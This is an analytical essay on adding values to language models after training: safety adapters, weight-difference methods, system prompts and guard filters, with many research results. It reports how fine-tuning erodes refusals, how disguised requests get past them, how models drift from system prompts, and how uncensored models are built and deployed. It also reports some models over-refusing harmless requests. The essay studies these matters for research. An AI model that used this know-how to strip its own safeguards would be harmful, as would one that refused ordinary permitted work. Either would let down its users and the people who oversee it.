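Because W stays the same, a deployer can store several adapters for one model, which suits the separate alignment that QuixiAI had in mind. But an adapter is fitted to the weights it was trained with. A Catholic charity that trained an adapter for Llama 3.1 would have to train another when it moved to a newer model, and it could share the adapter only with deployers who used the same base.

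### Adding the difference between two models

There is another way to put alignment into weights, and it needs no new training of the model that receives it. Take two copies of a model that differ only in their safety training and subtract one from the other, weight by weight. What remains is the change that safety training made. Then add that change to a third model descended from the same original:

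new weights = old weights + λ(aligned − unaligned)

The number λ sets the strength. At λ = 0 nothing happens, and at λ = 1 the model receives the whole difference.

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, used this to repair models, and called the method RESTA. They trained copies of the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had already aligned, on harmless material (general instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, as well as code and mathematics). The copies gave more harmful answers than the original. They then added half of the safety difference back to the copies. Across three existing benchmarks, the average share of harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% in the copies fine-tuned with adapters, and from 9.2% to 1.5% in those fine-tuned fully. The copies kept most of what they had learned.

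The method needs two models that differ only in safety, and these are hard to find. RLHF usually teaches helpfulness and harmlessness together, so subtracting a pretrained model from a chat model would give a mixture of both. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead made an unaligned copy of the aligned model and subtracted that. An uncensored fine-tune could be subtracted in the same way. But the values come from the aligned model, and a deployer who already has a model with the right values can usually run it directly. The method is therefore better suited to restoring values that later training has weakened than to creating new ones.

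That weakening is a problem for composable alignment. If a charity adds its values to a model and then trains it on the charity's own leaflets, the model may lose some of those values without the charity noticing, even if the leaflets are harmless. It would be safer to add the values last, or to test for them again after every change.

### How far harmful replies fall

By late 2025 researchers were getting larger reductions with adapters alone. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained adapters for the ordinary instruct versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The models' makers had already taught them to refuse some requests, but cleverly worded requests could often get round the refusals. The adapters were trained on 4,000 such requests, each paired with a safe reply. On WildJailbreak, a benchmark of disguised harmful requests,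 the share that succeeded fell from 40% to 8% for Qwen, from 18% to under 1% for Llama and from 57% to 7% for Mistral. On two other benchmarks, all three models ended at about 1% or less.

Disguised requests succeeded far more often when Mou and colleagues trained the adapters to prefer safe replies over harmful ones than when they trained them to imitate safe replies. With preference training, 29% of these requests still succeeded against Qwen, 11% against Llama and 40% against Mistral.

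These adapters all teach models to refuse what most people would call harmful. Deployers who want different values need different adapters, and training one for every possible choice soon becomes impractical: n policies can be switched on and off in 2ⁿ ways, so eight policies allow 256 combinations. In *Compliance2LoRA* (July 2026), Pathmanathan and Huang trained a single network that generates the adapter a deployer asks for.

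1. An embedding model turns the text of each policy, such as the one on privacy or the one on violence, into a list of numbers.
2. The network combines the lists for the policies that the deployer has switched on and ignores the others.
3. From the combination, the network produces the matrices A and B, and the deployer adds them to a model whose own weights stay fixed.

Pathmanathan and Huang put policies into a model's prompt, recorded its reasoning and answers, and then trained it to produce the same behaviour without the policies in the prompt. They started from two small reasoning models, 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on output from its R1 model. With every policy turned on, the share of unsafe replies to harmful requests fell from 29% to 10% in the smaller model and from 20% to 2% in the larger. Putting all the policies in the prompt instead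 gave somewhat higher rates, 13% and 6%, and used over three times as many tokens per reply in the larger model.

In September 2026 Campbell and colleagues, most of them at IBM, tried correcting replies after the model had written them. They used two versions of IBM's Granite 3.3, with 2 and 8 billion parameters. An adapter called the router checks the model's reply for six harms: profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour, violence and general harm. If it finds one, a second adapter trained for that harm rewrites the reply. The system can reuse the computation from the original reply, so the wait does not grow as the conversation gets longer.

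The router did well, scoring above 80% on a measure that counts both missed harms and false alarms, although a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters came close on two of the three datasets using only a prompt. The evidence for the correcting adapters is weaker. Two judge models compared each correction with the original reply, and they preferred corrections from the unmodified Granite models about as often as those from the adapters, so a deployer could have got much the same result by asking Granite to fix the reply. These preferences also can't be converted into a percentage of harmful replies before and after correction, so the size of the improvement isn't comparable with the other two experiments.

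### What the layer costs in ability

Developers have long worried that training a model to be harmless makes it worse at other things, a loss known as the "alignment tax". Mou and colleagues measured this loss by comparing adapters with full fine-tuning. They ran full fine-tuning twice, once on the safety examples alone and once with 12,000 ordinary instructions mixed in. In the table, harmful replies are those to WildJailbreak prompts, knowledge is the score on a broad multiple-choice exam called MMLU, and mathematics is the score on 500 competition-style problems.

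| Model | Safety training | Harmful replies (%) | Knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None added | 40.05 | 70.43 | 71.2 |
| | Full, safety data only | 0.05 | 67.22 | 60.4 |
| | Full, mixed data | 16.25 | 68.84 | 61.4 |
| | Adapter, safety data only | 7.80 | 69.47 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 18.30 | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| | Full, safety data only | 0.05 | 9.34 | 32.6 |
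| | Full, mixed data | 15.30 | 63.41 | 42.0 |
| | Adapter, safety data only | 0.45 | 53.49 | 45.6 |
| Mistral 7B | None added | 56.70 | 56.81 | 10.0 |
| | Full, safety data only | 0.00 | 6.25 | 0.4 |
| | Full, mixed data | 29.35 | 55.50 | 14.4 |
| | Adapter, safety data only | 7.15 | 53.36 | 12.6 |

Full fine-tuning on safety data alone nearly eliminated harmful replies but badly damaged two of the models. Llama scored 9 on the knowledge exam, well below the 25 expected from random guessing on four-option questions, so it can't merely have forgotten the answers. Mou and colleagues read the replies and found that the models often refused harmless questions. Adding ordinary instructions to the training data brought the knowledge scores back up, but many of the harmful replies returned.

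The adapters avoided most of this trade-off. Qwen and Llama lost less than 2% of their scores on every test of ability. Mistral lost about 6% on knowledge and 5% on open-ended conversation, which a deployer might well notice.

The adapters did less damage than full fine-tuning even though they changed most layers by a larger amount. Mou and colleagues explain this by the direction of the change. They broke each weight matrix into the main input directions it responds to, did the same for the change made by training, and measured the overlap between the two sets, where 0 means they are at right angles. The overlap was usually below 0.1 for adapters and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. A change at right angles to what the model already does should leave its existing abilities mostly intact. The adapters disturbed the model's internal activity less than full fine-tuning did on harmless requests,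 and more on disguised harmful ones.

Mou and colleagues also trained adapters on finance and on computer code. Both overlapped more than the safety adapter with what the model already did, and both did more damage to its general abilities. Refusing may be unusually easy to separate from the rest of a model. A Catholic adapter would have to change the content of answers as well as the refusals, so it may be more like the finance adapter than the safety one. If so, composable alignment would damage a model's general abilities more than the results for safety adapters suggest.

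The other two experiments provide less evidence about ability. Pathmanathan and Huang write that their method does not sacrifice task performance, but the results above measure safety, and a model that refuses well can still have become worse at arithmetic. In the IBM system, replies that the router judges harmless go to the user unchanged, so any loss of ability must come from false alarms and clumsy rewriting. The judges scored each correction only on harm, and Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that this could miss whether the corrected reply still answers the question.

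### Combining and switching modules

With composable alignment, a deployer should be able to combine several adapters on one model and switch off the ones it doesn't want. Combining them is mathematically simple, because two corrections to the same matrix can be added together. But adapters trained separately are not guaranteed to work properly together, because the second receives inputs that the first has already altered.

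Mou and colleagues came closest to stacking adapters when they split 15 ways of disguising a harmful request into three groups and trained on one group at a time. The share of disguised requests that succeeded against Llama fell from 18% to 11%, then to 6% and finally to 1.5%. Qwen's share fell from 40% to 15% over the three rounds. Both models kept most of their abilities, with Llama's conversation score falling by just under 4%. With full fine-tuning in three rounds, Llama's knowledge score dropped from 54 to 45, though this comparison slightly favors the adapters because the full fine-tuning also used a different training method. More importantly, all three rounds taught the same value. Combining an adapter for a church's teaching with one for medical caution could give quite different results, since the two might conflict.

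Switching policies off is a better test of whether a deployer can choose among them, and Pathmanathan and Huang tried combinations that the network had not been trained on. They counted the model's replies that contained explicit reasoning about each policy. When they switched off misinformation and privacy together in the larger model, the count fell from 266 to 61 for misinformation and from 172 to 81 for privacy. The count for sexual content, which was still on, changed only from 97 to 100. These results are close to what a deployer would want. But when they switched off privacy and sexual content, the count for misinformation rose from 266 to 359, even though that policy was still on.

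A policy can also still affect a model's replies after it is switched off. In a test before the final stage of training, the larger model gave safe replies to 91% of harmful requests with the relevant policy off, compared with 80% for the original model without an adapter. Some of the remaining policies may overlap with the one switched off. For example, a rule against helping criminals also covers a good deal of violence. This is reassuring for safety, but it means deployers can only partly switch a policy off.

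The IBM system's router picks one harm per reply, so a reply that is both violent and bigoted gets only one of the two corrections. Campbell and colleagues describe their approach as "composable, modular alignment" and stress that deployers can bring their own adapters, but they leave using several at once to future work. Adding or removing a module also means retraining the router a little.

All three experiments target harms that big companies already try to prevent. They show that a deployer can add this kind of caution to a finished model with little compute and, if it uses adapters, without much damage to the model. They are only indirect evidence that a deployer could add a Catholic or a Democratic layer in the same way.

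### Whether the starting model has to be unaligned

Hartford's claim that composable alignment must start from an unaligned instruct model is wrong if taken literally. Mou and colleagues built on models that already refused some requests, as did Bhardwaj and colleagues. Anthropic trained its harmless model from a pretrained model, and Hartford also started from one for WizardLM-Uncensored. Some more modest versions of the claim are right, however.

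Unaligned instruct models are useful to alignment researchers. Bai and colleagues needed one to write the bad first drafts. Bhardwaj and colleagues needed an unaligned counterpart to their model to isolate the effect of safety training, and they used an unaligned model to help write 550 harmful test questions. They kept that model's name secret to prevent misuse, so presumably others could have obtained it. These uses are a fair argument for giving researchers such models, but they don't require public release. A deployer who only wants to add a layer of alignment may never need an unaligned model.

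Hartford could also argue that starting from an uncensored model saves work. A deployer who starts from a pretrained model has to teach it conversation as well as values, and Bai and colleagues used more than 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness alone. An ordinary instruct model also saves the deployer the work of teaching conversation, but it comes with OpenAI's refusals. The argument therefore favors an uncensored model only if those refusals get in the deployer's way.

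Built-in refusals sometimes do prevent added values from taking effect. Pathmanathan and Huang found that switching off the policies on violence and some other serious harms made little difference to how safely the model replied, because its earlier training had already taught it to refuse. An added layer can easily forbid more than the underlying model does, but it is harder for it to permit more. A deployer who runs a service for crime novelists or security testers may therefore find that the model still refuses requests the new values would allow. Hartford is close to right about such a deployer, although it only needs a model without the refusals that block its work, not one without any refusals. The charity, which probably wants to discuss fewer topics than ChatGPT does, could manage well with Meta's ordinary release.

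An experiment would settle the matter if it added the same layer to a pretrained model, an ordinary instruct model and an uncensored one, all from the same family. None of the experiments above did this. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) compared adding the same safety data during and after the instruction training of models that answer questions about pictures. Adding the data afterwards, with 5,000 ordinary examples to preserve helpfulness, cut the success rate of harmful requests from as much as 80% to zero in many tests. For one LLaVA model, an adapter did about as well as full fine-tuning. Both let through almost no plain harmful requests, but 12% to 13% of those with a misleading string of text attached. Adding safety late to a model with little of it can therefore work well, though these results don't show whether the same layer would have worked better on an aligned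 model.

In the results of Mou and colleagues, Mistral initially gave the most harmful replies, and its adapter reduced its knowledge and conversational ability the most. Llama gave the fewest harmful replies both before and after. If that pattern held in general, adding alignment to an unaligned model would weaken its abilities more than adding it to an aligned one, which is the opposite of what Hartford needs. But the three models come from different companies and differ in much besides their safety training.

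### Safety that begins in pretraining

A more radical objection is that values added at the end don't last. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Pretraining* that unsafe patterns are very hard to remove once a model has learned them, so developers should build safety in from the start. They scored web pages for harmfulness and had another model rewrite the harmful ones with explanation and context. For instance, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They also used the worst pages as material for short moral lessons and for dialogues in which an assistant declines a request. Finally, they put a marker into harmful text so that the model would learn to predict the marker and could then avoid continuations where it was likely to come next. Together, these steps cut the success rate of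 harmful requests from 38.8% to 8.4% in a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

The same group then tested how long the effect lasts and when to introduce the safety material. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens, introducing the safety material at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. The models that never received it were trained only on text already judged safe. The group then gave all the models the same instruction training, including the same examples of refusals, and finally trained them on school mathematics problems, which are unrelated to safety.

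The clearest differences appeared after the training on mathematics. With ordinary text generation, the models that had started on the safety material after about 20% of pretraining best resisted harmful requests. When the models also used the marker to avoid harmful continuations, starting at the beginning of pretraining worked best. Models given the safety material earlier scored no lower on average on tests of ability. The models that had seen only safe text were the least safe immediately after pretraining, perhaps because they had learned too little about harmful content to recognise it.

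Studies disagree somewhat about how introducing safety material early affects helpfulness. Sam and colleagues found that it made models slightly more willing to answer harmless requests. But *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), which tests a rival method based on regular reflections about safety during pretraining, reports that the model from *Safety Pretraining* refused harmless requests so often that its ability to follow instructions dropped substantially. Maini and colleagues themselves mention only a modest effect on helpfulness. The rival method kept its model about as useful as one without the safety material, so starting early does not seem to make heavy over-refusal inevitable. These models are also very small by current standards, and the best starting time may be different for a large one.

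The evidence is a weaker argument against Hartford in particular than it first appears, because Meta and OpenAI also teach most of their refusals after pretraining, and experiments on Llama 2 showed that harmless fine-tuning erodes those too. The studies support building in safety during pretraining over relying on either a charity's adapter or a company's built-in refusals.

Anyone who wants both lasting safety and freely chosen values faces an awkward choice. Few deployers can afford to pretrain a model, so the values that last longest will be the ones the original developer put in. This benefits a charity that shares those values, but a deployer that disagrees with them may find that its own training changes them slowly. How slowly is unknown, because Sam and colleagues tested whether training on mathematics would erode the values by accident and did not try to replace them deliberately.

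## Adding alignment with system prompts and filters

A deployer can also control a model's inputs and outputs without changing its weights. This costs far less than training and doesn't require a special kind of model, and the deployer can change the rules in minutes.

### The path of one request

Suppose a Catholic charity runs an advice service on its website, and a visitor asks how to get a marriage annulled. In a system with every safeguard in place, the question takes this route:

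1. The charity's software puts the system prompt in front of the question. The prompt might tell the model to follow Church teaching on marriage and to direct anyone in danger to a helpline.
2. An input filter checks the question. If the question breaks the charity's rules, the visitor gets a fixed message and the model never runs.
3. The model writes a reply, working from the system prompt and the question together.
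4. An output filter checks the reply, since an innocent question can still lead to a harmful answer.
5. The visitor receives the reply, or a fixed message if the filter blocked it.

The filters are often guard models, which only classify text. Some products screen only the input or only the output, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, written in partnership with NVIDIA, a chip maker whose own guard models are in the comparison. Blocking a request early saves the cost of running the main model. Checking the output may delay the reply until the check finishes.

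In a hosted service like this one, the charity controls the system prompt and both filters, and the visitor controls only the question. If the charity rents its model from a company such as OpenAI, that company controls the weights and may run its own filters. Someone who runs the model on their own computer controls every part, so the measurements below matter mainly for hosted services.

### How well models keep to a system prompt

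Dolphin 3.0 relies on the system prompt for its alignment. Hartford and colleagues promise only that the model "will try its best to follow" the rules in that prompt, and the model card offers little evidence that it does. They list the evaluations as "TBD", but the card also includes a public leaderboard score of 76% on IFEval, a test of simple instructions that a program can check, such as length limits. Dolphin therefore probably fails to follow about a quarter of such instructions, even in a single exchange.

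Long conversations make this worse. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which Llama 2 70B, talking to itself, drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds. They suspected the cause was attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text when it chooses the next word. As the conversation grows, the system prompt becomes a smaller share of that text. Llama 2 is an old model, but *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that newer research found the same decline in several kinds of model.

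*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 11 models kept following rules over 50 turns of simulated conversation. The rules came from real users of chatbots, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and another model checked every reply. With one rule, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% with three rules from the start, and by 63% when the rules were added one at a time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with a single rule, but ended below 60% accuracy with three.

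These rules covered style and format and came from the user, so the figures don't directly measure how long a model will follow a safety rule in a system prompt. A ban on pronouns is also unusually hard to follow because it applies to every sentence, while a rule against explaining how to make weapons matters only when somebody asks.

When Canaverde and colleagues replaced an old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its initial level, which suggests that a deployer could reduce the drift by repeating the rules during a conversation. The improvement may be short, because accuracy then fell faster than it had the first time. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on a method for steering how strongly a model follows an instruction, reports that training on longer texts reduced the drift. System prompts also seem to work better on stronger models. In *One Battle After Another* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro followed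 instructions for nearly five turns longer with a system prompt describing the task than without one, while Llama 4 did slightly better without one.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* describes a 2024 finding by Yan and colleagues that models eventually go back to their default behaviour. If Dolphin and Llama forget their rules to the same extent, Dolphin is more dangerous, because an uncensored model answers most harmful requests by default. For a deployer who wants fewer refusals, such as a publisher of crime fiction, the risk is instead that an ordinary model may start refusing again halfway through a chapter.

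### Models trained to follow a written safety policy

Developers can also train a model to follow whatever safety policy is in the system prompt. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) did this at Microsoft in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, and they also tested something close to Hartford's plan.

They began with eight kinds of risk, such as violence and privacy violations. A policy could allow any combination of them, and they wrote out each of the 256 combinations in ten different wordings. They then collected several answers to each request and ranked them by penalty points:

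- a small penalty for each allowed risk in the answer
- a medium penalty for failing to address the request
- a large penalty for each forbidden risk

Under this scheme, a refusal ranks above an answer that breaks the policy but below a frank answer that the policy allows. The training used 122,000 pairs of better and worse answers and left out three kinds of risk to test how the models would handle unfamiliar policies.

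For comparison, they gave the same written policies to ordinary models and to versions whose refusals they had removed by fine-tuning. The table shows results for policies of the kind used in training. The remaining percentages, which the table doesn't show, are refusals and unhelpful answers.

| Model, given a written policy | Helpful and within the policy (%) | Helpful but against the policy (%) |
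|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.8 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o, refusals removed | 51.9 | 24.1 |
| GPT-4o, partly trained on policies | 55.7 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 15.8 | 34.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained on policies | 52.0 | 5.2 |

The results for ordinary models support Hartford's complaint. GPT-4o gave a helpful answer within the policy only a third of the time, largely because it refused requests the policy allowed. Removing its refusals fixed much of this problem, but the model then broke the policy 30 times as often. Its score on a general test of conversation and instruction-following hardly changed, from 9.03 to 8.98 out of 10. So a model can follow instructions well in general and still be bad at following an instruction to refuse certain requests.

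This is evidence against the idea that a deployer can align an uncensored model through its system prompt. It isn't conclusive, because Zhang and colleagues removed the refusals from finished models and may have trained them to comply regardless of the policy. A fine-tune made from a pretrained model, as Hartford's first ones were, might follow a policy better, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test one.

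Training on policies worked much better for Llama than removing refusals did. The trained model gave more than twice as many helpful answers allowed by the policy as Meta's original. It also broke the policy somewhat more often and scored about one point lower on average across four tests of general ability. On policies involving the risks kept out of training, 42.8% of its answers were helpful and allowed, and 8.0% were helpful but forbidden.

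The experiment also gives some evidence on whether alignment needs an unaligned starting point. Zhang and colleagues gave the same training to another version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had only learned to imitate sample answers and broke the written policies 17.9% of the time. After training, 47.6% of its answers were helpful and allowed and 6.0% were helpful and forbidden, slightly worse on both counts than the model that started from Meta's release. The two starting models differ in more than their refusals, but these results give no sign that the less cautious one was a better starting point. An unaligned model was useful for producing the training data, since a version of GPT-4o without refusals wrote some of the answers.

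A deployer could therefore configure a model's values without anyone releasing a model that has none. But this depends on the model's provider acting as a gatekeeper. Zhang and colleagues want the provider to review each policy before using it and never to give end users direct access to the configurable model, because a malicious user could write a malicious policy. Hartford would presumably object that a company would again be deciding which values are acceptable. And if the company published the weights, it could no longer review policies or restrict access.

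Later work allows finer control. *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) presents a model that reasons about categories of risk and can respond differently to each. It also describes a 2025 method by Si and colleagues, in which a special token switches one model between constructive, unfiltered and refusing modes. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) moves the written policy into training, where one model scores answers against the policy and another learns from the scores. A deployer who used this method would train its own rules into the model's weights.

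### How a guard model turns a policy into a verdict

Traditional filters learn from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. They infer the policy only from these labels, so a deployer who changes the policy has to retrain the filter.

OpenAI released two open-weight guard models in October 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the deployer gives the model a policy and a piece of text, and the model reasons about how the policy applies to the text before giving a verdict. The deployer can read the reasoning, reword the policy and try again.

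For example, the policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for these models defines a "request" for harmful content and a "benign mention", which raises a sensitive topic for education, news, fiction or prevention. It lists nine areas of harm, including weapons, fraud and self-harm, and gives six examples with the correct verdicts. A question about the deadliest terrorist attacks in history and a request for a steamy romance scene between consenting adults are both safe. The Catholic charity could reverse the verdict on romance by editing a few lines of the policy, without changing the main model or the guard.

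A more recent guard model from the French company Mistral takes a policy in the form of a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?" Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) says the model, Shieldstral, has 3 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. It writes no reasoning. Instead, it computes one number for "yes" and one for "no", and turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

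score = exp(yes) / (exp(yes) + exp(no))

By default, any score above 0.5 counts as a violation. A children's charity could lower that threshold to catch more violations, though this would also cause more false alarms, and a publisher of thrillers could raise it.

Reasoning makes a guard slower and takes more computing power. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning. To reduce this, it has small, fast classifiers choose which text the reasoning model examines. It also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

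### Detection rates and false alarms

A filter can miss a violation or raise a false alarm about something the policy allows. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared guard models on two tests that use written policies. The paper's own test, AdaptiveSafety, consists mostly of records of AI agents using tools, judged under policies of up to 100 rules. The other, DynaBench, comes from the makers of DynaGuard, a rival guard model. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the detection and precision figures published in *AdaGuard*.

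| Model | AdaptiveSafety: caught (%) | AdaptiveSafety: false alarms (%) | DynaBench: caught (%) | DynaBench: false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard 8B | 82 | 3 | 75 | 21 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 73 | 45 | 69 | 9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94 | 42 | 75 | 9 |

AdaGuard and DynaGuard each did well on its own makers' test but raised many more false alarms on the other's. A deployer with an unusual policy should expect results closer to those on the unfamiliar test. Qwen3Guard also received the policies, but it still applied its own fixed categories of harm and caught almost nothing on DynaBench. The comparison is partly unfair, since DynaBench includes rules such as "Never use emojis", which no general safety filter would enforce. *LPG* (2026) tested other guards on other policies and likewise found that those with fixed categories got much worse when the policy changed.

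*Shieldstral* (2026) reports the same problem in training. After training on public safety data alone, the model caught only 46% of violations in unfamiliar categories, though 91% of its alarms were correct. Training on artificial examples of similar but distinct violations raised the share caught to 95%, but only 76% of the alarms were then correct. Blending the weights of several versions produced a model that caught 86% of violations, with 92% of its alarms correct.

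How a deployer writes its policy can matter as much as which guard it picks. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that stops coding assistants from leaking confidential data. It reports that the filter blocked 96.5% of violations with 3.0% false alarms when given a carefully written policy, while the same model with a one-line policy blocked 60.1%. A charity without anyone to write and test a policy would probably be closer to the lower figure.

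Longer policies with exceptions are harder still. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports results on an internal test that counts an answer as correct only if the guard gets every one of several policies right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3%, and the general model it was built from scored 32.5%. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) asked models to name every rule that a conversation had broken, under policies at three levels of difficulty.

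| Policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, all correct (%) | GPT-5.5, all correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| About 16 separate rules | 38.6 | 54.0 |
| About 29 rules, with exceptions and conditions | 2.0 | 35.3 |
| About 33 rules, in invented terminology | 0.2 | 12.9 |

A filter doesn't need the whole list to know that it should block something, so these scores understate how well guards would work in use. But the models made worrying mistakes. They reacted to keywords without checking whether the speaker had endorsed or rejected an idea, and they applied exceptions that didn't fit the case. When the test presented one rule at a time with the relevant context, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard's score on policies with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. Deployers can do the same, but they would have to run the guard many times for each conversation.

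### What these rates mean for a service

In this invented example, a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest.

- Harmful requests that get through: 1,000 × 0.10 = 100
- Good requests blocked: 99,000 × 0.02 = 1,980

More than two thirds of the 2,880 requests the filter blocks are legitimate. The filter rarely misjudges a good request, but good requests outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1. If it instead performed as AdaGuard did on DynaBench, it would let through about 250 harmful requests and block about 21,000 good ones. Error rates should be lower on real traffic, since benchmarks contain many deliberately difficult cases.

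Now suppose the model behind the filter has built-in refusals and declines 80% of harmful requests. It answers 20 of the 100 that pass the filter, while an uncensored model would answer nearly all of them. To get down to 20 with an uncensored model, the filter would have to catch 98% of harmful requests, and lowering its threshold to do so would block more good ones. The example leaves out the fact that built-in refusals would also block some good requests. A deployer can adjust a filter that blocks too much, but can't easily adjust refusals in the weights.

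The figure of 20 assumes that the filter and the model make independent mistakes, so that the model is as likely to refuse a request the filter missed as any other. More generally:

harmful requests answered = harmful requests × share the filter misses × share of those that the model answers

If the model refuses only half of the 100 harmful requests that the filter misses, 50 get through. If it refuses none of them, all 100 get through and the built-in refusals add nothing. The model would still refuse 80% of harmful requests overall, but the filter would already have caught all of those.

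The filter and the main model are likely to fail on some of the same requests, because requests that are hard for one model to judge tend to be hard for others. In *SafePyramid*, models from different companies nearly all did worse as the policies became harder. The risk should be greatest when the filter and the main model are closely related. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues tried using each model as the filter for its own answers. The Llama without refusals gave forbidden answers 34.3% of the time both before and after filtering. A deployer who runs an uncensored model therefore needs a filter built from a different base model. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI fine-tuned from its gpt-oss models, may be a poor filter for an uncensored version of gpt-oss.

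### What a filter cannot supply

Most filters can only pass a text or block it, and many requests call for something in between. One test policy in *Controllable Safety Alignment* is for a book publisher in the Arab and Islamic regions that doesn't allow alcohol in its books. When a user asked for a story about someone who opens a bar, an ordinary model wrote about cold beer and wine, which a filter would have to block. The model trained on policies wrote about a woman who opens a bar serving juice, coffee and tea.

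Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues compared the trained model with a less restricted one on 200 requests written by people, under five realistic policies. Human judges removed the less restricted model's forbidden answers, which amounts to a perfect filter. The filtered model gave helpful, permitted answers to 64.5% of requests and the trained model to 77.0%, but the trained model also gave forbidden answers to 8.0%. The two scored about the same when those forbidden answers were counted against the trained model. A service where one forbidden answer could be disastrous might still prefer the filter, if a perfect one were available. The trained model did worst on requests that it could safely fulfil only in part.

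The *Policy Gateway* that Abliteration sells with its unrestricted model can rewrite, redact, summarise or escalate as well as refuse. Customers can simulate a new policy before rolling it out.

Rewriting replies again requires judgement about what makes a good answer. If a visitor tells the charity's advice service that she wants to die, an output filter can block a dangerous reply, but the main model has to write a reply that takes her seriously and tells her whom to call. If the charity has chosen an uncensored model, the quality of that reply depends on the system prompt, further training, or whatever caution the model's makers happened to leave in.

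## Whether deployers add the layer

Hartford concedes that a popular public chatbot should resist dangerous questions. If the chatbot runs on an uncensored model, this resistance depends on the deployer adding training, system prompts or filters.

A deployer can also add a layer that does nothing for public safety. A company that writes a system prompt telling its model to ignore ethics has chosen the model's values, which is all composability requires. Hartford's concession about public chatbots also requires the layer to restrain the model. How often deployers add a restraining layer probably depends on who they are.

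### Who has a reason to add one

Someone who runs a model on a laptop only for themselves has almost no reason to restrain it. But a parent who sets one up on a shared family computer is a deployer with users, and may well want it to refuse some of a twelve-year-old's requests.

The developer of a hobby application, such as a free storytelling bot, has users to protect but little to gain from protecting them. Nobody pays for the work, and a filter needs computing power. In the survey by 10a Labs, 41% of the uncensored models on Hugging Face had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, the sizes that run most easily on laptops and home graphics cards. On such a machine, even a small guard model like Shieldstral would use memory that the chat model needs. A few sentences in the system prompt would require no second model, but in Microsoft's experiment the models without refusals often violated the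 written policy they had been given.

Lambert guessed in Interconnects in June 2023 that most companies start testing their models for harmful output "for entirely reputational reasons". They want to keep customers happy and avoid the kind of coverage Meta got for its model Galactica. But if a company's customers came to it because other services refused their requests, adding refusals could damage its reputation.

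A malicious operator, such as someone selling a tool for writing fraudulent emails, wants a model that complies. They will ignore advice to restrain it and may add instructions that make it comply more readily.

### What people build with uncensored models

The largest count of what people build comes from 10a Labs, whose survey runs from January 2024 to early March 2026. They searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, some of them Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific makers had published. This turned up 17,727 repositories, the folders in which an account publishes its files. GPT-5 then classified 3,471 of them as original uncensored models and 8,164 as copies that other people had repackaged, mostly by compressing them to run on ordinary hardware. It classified another 547 as blends of several models, 178 as datasets for removing safeguards, and the remaining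 30% as irrelevant.

They also searched GitHub for the names of uncensored models, for phrases describing applications that use them, and for topic tags. Out of 44,705 candidates, they kept 1,643 applications that use an uncensored model, recommend one or select one by default. General chatbots made up 37% of these, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. Sexual roleplay and storytelling accounted for 92 applications, or about 6%. The number of new applications grew from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025.

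10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that depends on the absence of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous because the same functions could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It reports no group of plainly legitimate applications, so a writing tool for crime novelists would presumably count as ambiguous.

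Dolphin models power 499 of the applications, far more than their share of the supply would suggest. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Ollama, whose registry, or online library, includes Dolphin, so a developer can install it with a single command. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of the applications, while 14% mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. The timing also suggests that developers use what is easy to install. The growth in applications began in mid-2025, as Ollama's registry matured, several months before Heretic raised the production of original uncensored models from about 89 a month to about 338.

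This is in tension with another of the survey's conclusions, that developers of the ambiguous applications deliberately chose to do without safety constraints. Some surely did, but a program that summarises documents rarely needs an uncensored model. Its developer may have picked Dolphin because it was available and followed instructions well, and may never have thought about safeguards. For Hartford this is arguably worse than a deliberate choice, because his advice assumes the deployer knows that the model lacks them.

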